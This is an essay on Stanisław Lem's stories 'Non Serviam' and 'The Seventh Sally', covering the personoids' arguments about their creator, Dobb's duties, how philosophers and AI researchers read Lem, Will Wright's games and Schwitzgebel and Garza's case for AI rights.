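Dobb's own experiment has run for eight years. It began with six personoids in an eight-dimensional universe, whom he named ADAN, ADNA, ANAD, DANA, DAAN and NAAD. They reproduce by dividing, and after 2,000 to 2,500 years of their time they have reached the three-hundredth generation. About once a year Dobb slows the machine down to listen. The personoids don't notice, because everything in their world slows down together. He can follow an argument and even record a private train of thought, so he knows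 his subjects far better than King Excelsius knew his.

### A wager and ADAN's answer

By the eighth generation, some personoids had begun to believe in a single personal Creator. Much later, a thinker called EDAN 197 arrived at the argument humans call Pascal's wager, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. If God doesn't exist, a believer loses little by believing. If God does exist, the believer gains eternal life. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is what a believer gives up, the expected value of believing is *p* × ∞ − *c*. This is infinite for any *p* above zero, so believing is the better choice.

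ADAN 300 answers that EDAN's God wants love and service as well as belief, and he asks what such a God could fairly demand. Lem spreads the reply over a long conversation, but its core comes down to eight steps:

1. If God exists, God is all-powerful and could make his existence as certain as that of the objects around us.
2. He has not done so, and reasonable people can argue on either side.
3. No just court condemns anyone for denying the existence of something whose existence is uncertain.
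4. So a just God cannot punish unbelief.
5. If God punishes it anyway, he is not perfectly just, and we can no longer rely on anything we assumed about him.
6. What happens in this world is certain, whereas any reward or punishment beyond it is a guess.
7. Persons can do without harming one another, and they have an agreement to treat others as others treat them.
8. This agreement is a firmer basis for duties than a guess, so those duties hold whether or not God exists.

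In *Poetry, Philosophy, or Science?*, Mudhammam (2014) quoted the third step on an atheist forum, using the English wording from *The Mind's I*: "when there is no full certainty, there is no full accountability". The fourth and fifth steps together are meant to block the wager. If God is just, unbelievers are safe, and if he isn't, believers aren't safe either, since he might break his promises to them.

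ADAN then argues that the personoids don't even owe God thanks for creating them. They would have to know that existing is better than not existing, and he doesn't see how anyone could prove that. He adds that nobody can do a favour to someone who doesn't exist. When another personoid, EDNA, suggests that love might connect them to God, he replies that one can love someone without knowing whether they love in return, but not without knowing whether they exist. He concludes that "Nothing is due Him" and that the personoids should serve only themselves.

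### Resisting ADAN

ADAN uses game theory to support the third step, but he misapplies it. He says that a God who demands full accountability under uncertainty destroys the symmetry of the game and turns it into a non-zero-sum game. But a game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the others lose, whether or not it is symmetrical, and many symmetrical games are not zero-sum. The third step is a moral claim about fair punishment, and the game theory adds nothing to it.

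As a moral claim, it is attractive but too broad. Courts do punish people who act recklessly under uncertainty, such as a driver who reverses without checking whether a child is behind the car. A believer could say that unbelievers are just as reckless because they haven't looked at the available evidence. ADAN can reply that the driver risked harming someone else, while an honest unbeliever who has weighed the evidence has not. But this reply doesn't cover unbelievers who never thought about the matter.

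The wager also works without punishment. It needs only an infinite reward for believers, which a just God might give as a gift he owes to nobody. Someone who declines a dinner invitation can't call missing the dinner a punishment. ADAN's best answer is that withholding eternal life from people who judged the evidence honestly amounts to a penalty, but the fourth step doesn't prove that.

His friend NAAD suggests another way out, that God may want faith to rank above logic. ADAN thinks it would be incoherent, or at least mathematically inelegant, to give creatures a logic and then require them to sacrifice it. He seems too confident here. Human parents give their children good judgment and still hope for some trust beyond the evidence, although parents can at least show that they exist.

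The eighth step holds up better. Even if Fodor were right about toy worlds and ADAN were wrong about every object around him, NAAD would still be a person whom he could absorb and destroy. But the agreement works because personoids can help and harm each other, and they can do neither to Dobb. If duties come only from reciprocity, then Dobb and the personoids owe each other nothing.

### Dobb's silence

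In his afterword, Dobb accepts ADAN's argument, at least as it applies to himself. He can shrink the personoids' world, speed up its time and destroy them, but he thinks none of this entitles him to love, gratitude or service. He imagines connecting a huge extra unit to his computer as an afterlife, where he would reward personoids who had believed in him and annihilate or torture the rest. He says this would be shameless egotism and vile revenge. A colleague, Dr Ian Combay, once suggested that Dobb convince the personoids that he exists. Dobb refuses because it would look as if he wanted something in return, and he asks what they could say that wouldn't leave him deeply ashamed.

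Dobb's power is limited. The electricity bills come every quarter, and his superiors at the university will soon want him to end the experiment by switching off the machine. He promises to delay this as long as he can, which he says is all he can do and no more than his duty. ADAN had suspected that God might not be all-powerful, and had said that such a being would deserve pity and perhaps even love, but none of the personoids' theologies allows for a God limited by money.

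Dobb does everything ADAN asks of a maker. ADAN objects to a God who withholds certainty and then demands faith, and Dobb also withholds certainty but demands nothing. Yet ADAN argues almost entirely about what a maker may claim and hardly addresses what he must give. *Personetics* finds Lem clear that the created owe their creator nothing but "relatively ambivalent" about what the creator owes them. Dobb supplies a better basis for such a debt than reciprocity when he says he is responsible because he made and confined the personoids.

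Dobb does badly by that standard. His computer can hold only a hundred personoids, and Lem's reviewer mentions in passing that the experiment has involved periodic liquidations of the "demographic surplus". Dobb is horrified at the idea of annihilating personoids for not believing in him, but his experiment has been annihilating them for lack of room. That motive is less ugly, but the result for the personoids is the same. Dobb could presumably have avoided the liquidations by making the personoids divide less often, since he can change the conditions of their existence.

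Dobb's silence is easier to defend. The personoids have been getting on with their lives and their philosophy, and if they knew about the university's budget, they would live in dread of a shutdown they couldn't prevent. But Dobb talks instead about how ashamed he would feel, so his silence protects him at least as much as it protects them.

Dobb also treats switching off the machine as the end of the personoids' world, though it might not have to be. If they can't tell when he slows their time down, they presumably wouldn't notice if he stored the machine's state and someone restarted it ten years later. A maker who felt responsible for them might at least look into this. Dobb also asks what the personoids could say to him, and the obvious answer is that they could ask him not to turn them off.

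## How philosophers and AI researchers read Lem after 1981

*The Mind's I* was only partly responsible for introducing Lem to English-speaking philosophers of mind and AI researchers. It introduced Dennett and some of its readers to him, but Lem already had an American readership by 1981, and the philosophers who have since recommended him mostly name a novel that the anthology doesn't contain.

### Lem in English before 1981

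Seabury Press published several of Lem's books in the 1970s. Kandel's translation of *The Cyberiad* was nominated for the National Book Award in 1975, according to *A Kingdom in the Box* (2015), an article on Lem's official website. The novelist Jonathan Lethem writes in *My Year of Reading Lemmishly*, in the London Review of Books, that he read Lem's books in a spree when he was young and still has four of the Seabury hardcovers.

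In 1976 the writer Theodore Sturgeon called Lem the most widely read science fiction writer in the world, according to the profile *Stanislaw Lem*. By then Lem was also notorious among his American colleagues, and the Science Fiction Writers of America had revoked his honorary membership in 1975 over an article published in English as "Looking Down on Science Fiction". Scholars were reading him too, and the journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed Jarzębski's essay on him in 1977.

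So Lem was well known to people who read or studied science fiction, but a philosopher of mind might not be one of them, and Dennett wasn't. Programmers could also come across Lem through "fortune", a Unix program that prints random quotations. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Stanisław Lem's "A Perfect Vacuum"* recalls that two comic poems from *The Cyberiad* were added to its database, one about a haircut and the other a love poem in the language of pure mathematics. Neither comes from the three pieces in the anthology, so whoever added them had probably read *The Cyberiad* itself.

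The anthology's back cover, which Erowid reproduces, mentions Lem and "his Princess Ineffabelle, her circuits glowing red and gold". Publishers like to advertise names that buyers already know, so this is a small sign that Lem attracted readers to the book, which also introduced others to him.

### Barnouw's case for the sceptics

The literary scholar Dagmar Barnouw (1983) read Lem as a satirist of the people who expect to build machine minds, whereas Hofstadter and Dennett had used his stories to make readers take such minds seriously. In "Melancholy Here Now", a review for *Science Fiction Studies*, she discussed *The Mind's I* together with *Mind Design*, a collection of papers on AI edited by the philosopher John Haugeland. She suggested *The Cyberiad* as reading for AI researchers. She also praised Lem's stories "The Mask" and "The Accident", which Hofstadter and Dennett did not reprint.

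Barnouw attacks the assumption that a mind is an information-processing system. She thinks researchers argue in a circle when they describe a person as such a system and then treat the description as a discovery. She also thinks this description leaves too much out. Haugeland himself admits that a mood such as melancholy would affect everything else a mind takes in. Skilled typists and drivers act faster than they can think. And a scientist who finds a new way of understanding something can't be applying an existing standard of good sense.

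In her view, researchers overlook all this because they never ask what it would be like to be the mind they are building. Neither do Trurl and Klapaucius, who "say 'GOAL' and feel the power at their fingertips", and who order a machine to understand without knowing what understanding requires. Barnouw compares them with AI researchers whom their colleague Drew McDermott had criticized for taking imaginary programs for granted. These researchers would mention a "natural language interface" that nobody had written, or call a tentative attempt at processing very simple stories a "story-understanding module". The joke is sharper in Lem because his two inventors are man-made minds themselves, and know as little about their own minds as about their machines'.

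The comparison doesn't fit "The Seventh Sally", which Barnouw never discusses by name. In that story, Klapaucius challenges Trurl to prove that the people in the box feel nothing, and so raises the question that she says the two robots neglect. Trurl also makes the opposite mistake from the colleagues McDermott described, who overestimated how much their programs understood. Trurl may have created more feeling than he is willing to admit.

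Barnouw mentions "Non Serviam" only in a list of the book's contents. The story's fictional reviewer would agree with her that reasoning without emotion doesn't make a mind, but he thinks, like the editors, that a program can supply the emotion.

Barnouw often finds the Reflections unhelpful, especially Hofstadter's, which in her opinion tend to "self-indulgence, even cuteness". She accuses him of picking at other writers' ideas without real curiosity, using Lem as her example. The single page on "The Princess Ineffabelle" supports this charge. It is less fair to the commentary on "Non Serviam", which at least brings in Fodor's argument that all of SHRDLU's beliefs are false.

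She is most interested in the book's quarrel with Searle. She takes his side, but adds social history to his appeal to the biology of the brain. People grow up inside the situations they talk about, while a programmer has to describe each situation to a computer from the outside. One of her examples is a program that had information about restaurants but couldn't distinguish a kitchen that had run out of food from a customer eating the chef. Today's language models can easily make that distinction, so the example no longer supports her argument. Her claim that a machine can handle words correctly without understanding them doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. But her appeal to social history doesn't clearly exclude Lem's personoids, who have lived and argued with one another for three hundred generations.

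Critics of AI have continued to recommend Lem. *Frankenstein's Children* (Farrell 2016) discusses a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski about what Farrell calls silly claims by philosophers about AI. Cegłowski said that people needed better science fiction, and that Lem's was already available in good English translations and just needed better distribution. If he was right, Lem was still not a familiar author in Silicon Valley thirty-five years after *The Mind's I* was published.

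The Dutch reviewer Michael Morreau thought that only an actual machine could settle the matter, however convincingly people like Lem wrote about thinking machines. "The Seventh Sally" suggests that even a machine might not be enough, since Trurl builds one and still can't tell whether anyone inside it feels pain.

### Readers who came through the anthology

The best evidence that the anthology introduced Lem to anyone comes from readers who say so, including Dennett and the blogger who wrote *Personetics* after finding the book in a shop in 2005. The blogger, a lifelong science fiction reader, knew of Lem's "ferocious intellect" and harsh manner but couldn't recall reading him. After scanning "Non Serviam", the blogger couldn't think of an equivalent writer working in 2005. The post is good evidence about one reader, but nothing in it suggests a professional interest in philosophy or AI.

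The Dutch director Piet Hoenderdos almost certainly took Lem's story from the anthology. His film *Victim of the Brain* (1988) combines interviews with Hofstadter with adaptations of three pieces from the book: Lem's "The Seventh Sally", Miedaner's story about the whimpering machine, and Dennett's "Where Am I?", in which surgeons separate Dennett's brain from his body. The film is in English, but Dutch television showed it several times in the late 1980s, so it is weak evidence of how philosophers in Britain or America read Lem.

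Teaching materials are harder to interpret. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Related Resources* recommends the anthology to students who want more philosophy, in an entry that doesn't mention Lem. The University of San Diego hosts the full text of Lem's "The Seventh Sally", presumably for a course, without the Reflections or any note of its source. Both *The Cyberiad* and the anthology print Kandel's translation, so the wording doesn't show which book the text was copied from.

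The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel unintentionally collected some evidence against the claim. For *Philosophers' Science Fiction / Speculative Fiction Recommendations* (2016), he asked professional philosophers for ten works each, and 48 contributed. Eight chose something by Lem, which tied him with the novelist Greg Egan, behind only Ursula K. Le Guin, Ted Chiang and Philip K. Dick. Five of the eight named *Solaris*, and one named *The Cyberiad*, which contains two of the anthology's three Lem pieces. Nobody specifically named "The Seventh Sally" or "Non Serviam". The philosopher of consciousness David Chalmers recommended Egan and Isaac Asimov but not Lem.

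The list suggests that Lem's standing among these philosophers depends mostly on books other than the anthology. They may still have read it, since someone choosing ten favourites may well pick a famous novel over a nine-page story. Some recent writers start from his nonfiction. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025), for instance, discusses Lem's *Summa Technologiae* and the problems that copying a person would raise for individuality.

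Hofstadter discussed Lem again in *Le Ton beau de Marot* (1997), a book about translation. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Hofstadter, Douglas*, its commentary on Lem is particularly about Kandel's English translations.

### SimCity and The Sims

The game designer Will Wright put "The Seventh Sally" to its best-known use. For his first game, *Raid on Bungeling Bay* (1984), he wrote an editor for laying out enemy territory, and found that he enjoyed building cities more than blowing them up. His neighbour Bruce Joffe, an urban planner, told him about Jay Forrester of MIT, who modelled cities on computers. Wright read Lem's story at about the same time, according to *Will Wright's City in a Box* (2016). In a talk reported in PC Gamer's *Will Wright at BAFTA*, he named the story as the second big inspiration for *SimCity* (1989).

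Wright got the idea of a whole society in a box, with the controls on the outside, from Lem, but the mathematics came from other sources. Forrester's method describes a city with stocks, such as population, and flows, such as the birth rate. Wright combined it with a grid like the one in Conway's Game of Life, so that pollution could spread from one square to the next and lower the value of nearby land.

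Players of *SimCity* govern by statistics, as King Excelsius does, and some of them, like him, enjoyed abusing their power. Wright noticed that people trying an early version soon found the bulldozer, knocked down a building by accident, laughed and went on to flatten the city. He added a menu of disasters so that they could destroy things until they'd had enough. He noticed that they then became absorbed in rebuilding, which was much harder. The destruction harms no citizens, because the game keeps track of totals and contains no individuals who could suffer.

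*The Sims* (2000) let players torment individual characters, but those characters had very little mind. Wright explained that most of their intelligence was in the objects around them. A coffee machine, for example, contained the instructions for using it, so the sims seemed smarter with every expansion pack that added new objects. Klapaucius could point to what went on inside Trurl's subjects, but a sim's behaviour comes largely from the objects around it.

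Wright could have read the story in either book, but *The Cyberiad* is the likelier source because *A Kingdom in the Box* quotes him naming that book as a favourite and talking about Lem's stories in general. Players who typed "klapaucius" into the first version of *The Sims* received 1,000 units of the game's money.

Some of Lem's idea has come back to the study of artificial minds through Wright. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) includes a category of "simulants", digital minds that live in simulated environments for entertainment, art or research, and gives Wright's *The Sims* as a familiar example. The game's characters aren't conscious, but the paper raises the possibility that simulants could one day be the largest group of digital minds.

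### A footnote on the duties of makers

Lem's story has a small but more direct place in the philosophy of AI. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible AIs would deserve the same moral consideration as human beings, because they wouldn't differ from us in any morally relevant way. They then consider the objection that such beings would owe their existence to their makers, and so couldn't complain if the makers ended it.

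Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, the owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple who kill their happy child on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen, but that does not excuse the killing. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making such a robot would create a responsibility for it, just as having a child does.

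The argument also applies to simulated worlds. Someone running a version of *The Sims* with conscious characters would be a god to them and would probably have a duty to make sure they didn't suffer needlessly. In a note to this passage, Schwitzgebel and Garza cite "The Seventh Sally" and a story by Mark Twain as tales of creators who feel too little obligation. They cite Lem's story from *The Cyberiad*, not from the anthology. They use it to illustrate an intuition, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

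Schwitzgebel and Garza don't cite "Non Serviam", although Dobb faces almost the same problem with his quarterly electricity bills as the one raised by the robot's $10 a month. They also don't apply their two rules for designing AIs to Trurl, who breaks both. One rule is to create only AIs whose moral status is clear, and Trurl deliberately did the opposite. The other is to design AIs so that people's emotional reactions to them match their moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that conscious beings in a simulated world might get too little sympathy if people outside had no good way of interacting with them. Trurl's subjects live under glass, and the cheers of thousands of them sound like mice to the king.

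### Lem's opinion and later retellings

It is unclear what Lem thought of *The Mind's I*. He was usually harsh about American writing. In letters to Kandel quoted in *Stanislaw Lem* (2016), he called Thomas Pynchon's *Gravity's Rainbow* a "demented dud" and American science fiction "hyped-up trash". When he lost his honorary membership, he told Kandel that the opinion of morons was worth nothing to him. An anthology that put him beside Turing and Borges might have pleased him more, but this is a guess. In the mid-1980s he described himself as an "unwitting philosopher" who had never felt the urge to address the world on philosophy. He later wrote about Searle's Chinese room argument, but it was famous by then, so he need not have learned of it from *The Mind's I*.

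People who retell "The Seventh Sally" often settle a question that Lem leaves open, which is whether the inhabitants of Trurl's model really suffer. According to *A Kingdom in the Box*, the model was so perfect that it became reality and its inhabitants truly suffered, but in the story this is only Klapaucius's opinion.

*Book Freak #220*, a July 2026 recommendation of the anthology, goes further and describes the story as being about "tiny beings who beg their maker not to switch off their world". In the story, Trurl's subjects never speak to him, and they have already escaped by the time he thinks of destroying their kingdom. The recommender may have confused it with "Non Serviam", where the university may make Dobb switch off the machine, but the personoids don't know about Dobb, so they can't beg him either. The invented plea makes the story more touching but would add little to Klapaucius's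 argument, since one of the dolls he describes already begs for mercy.
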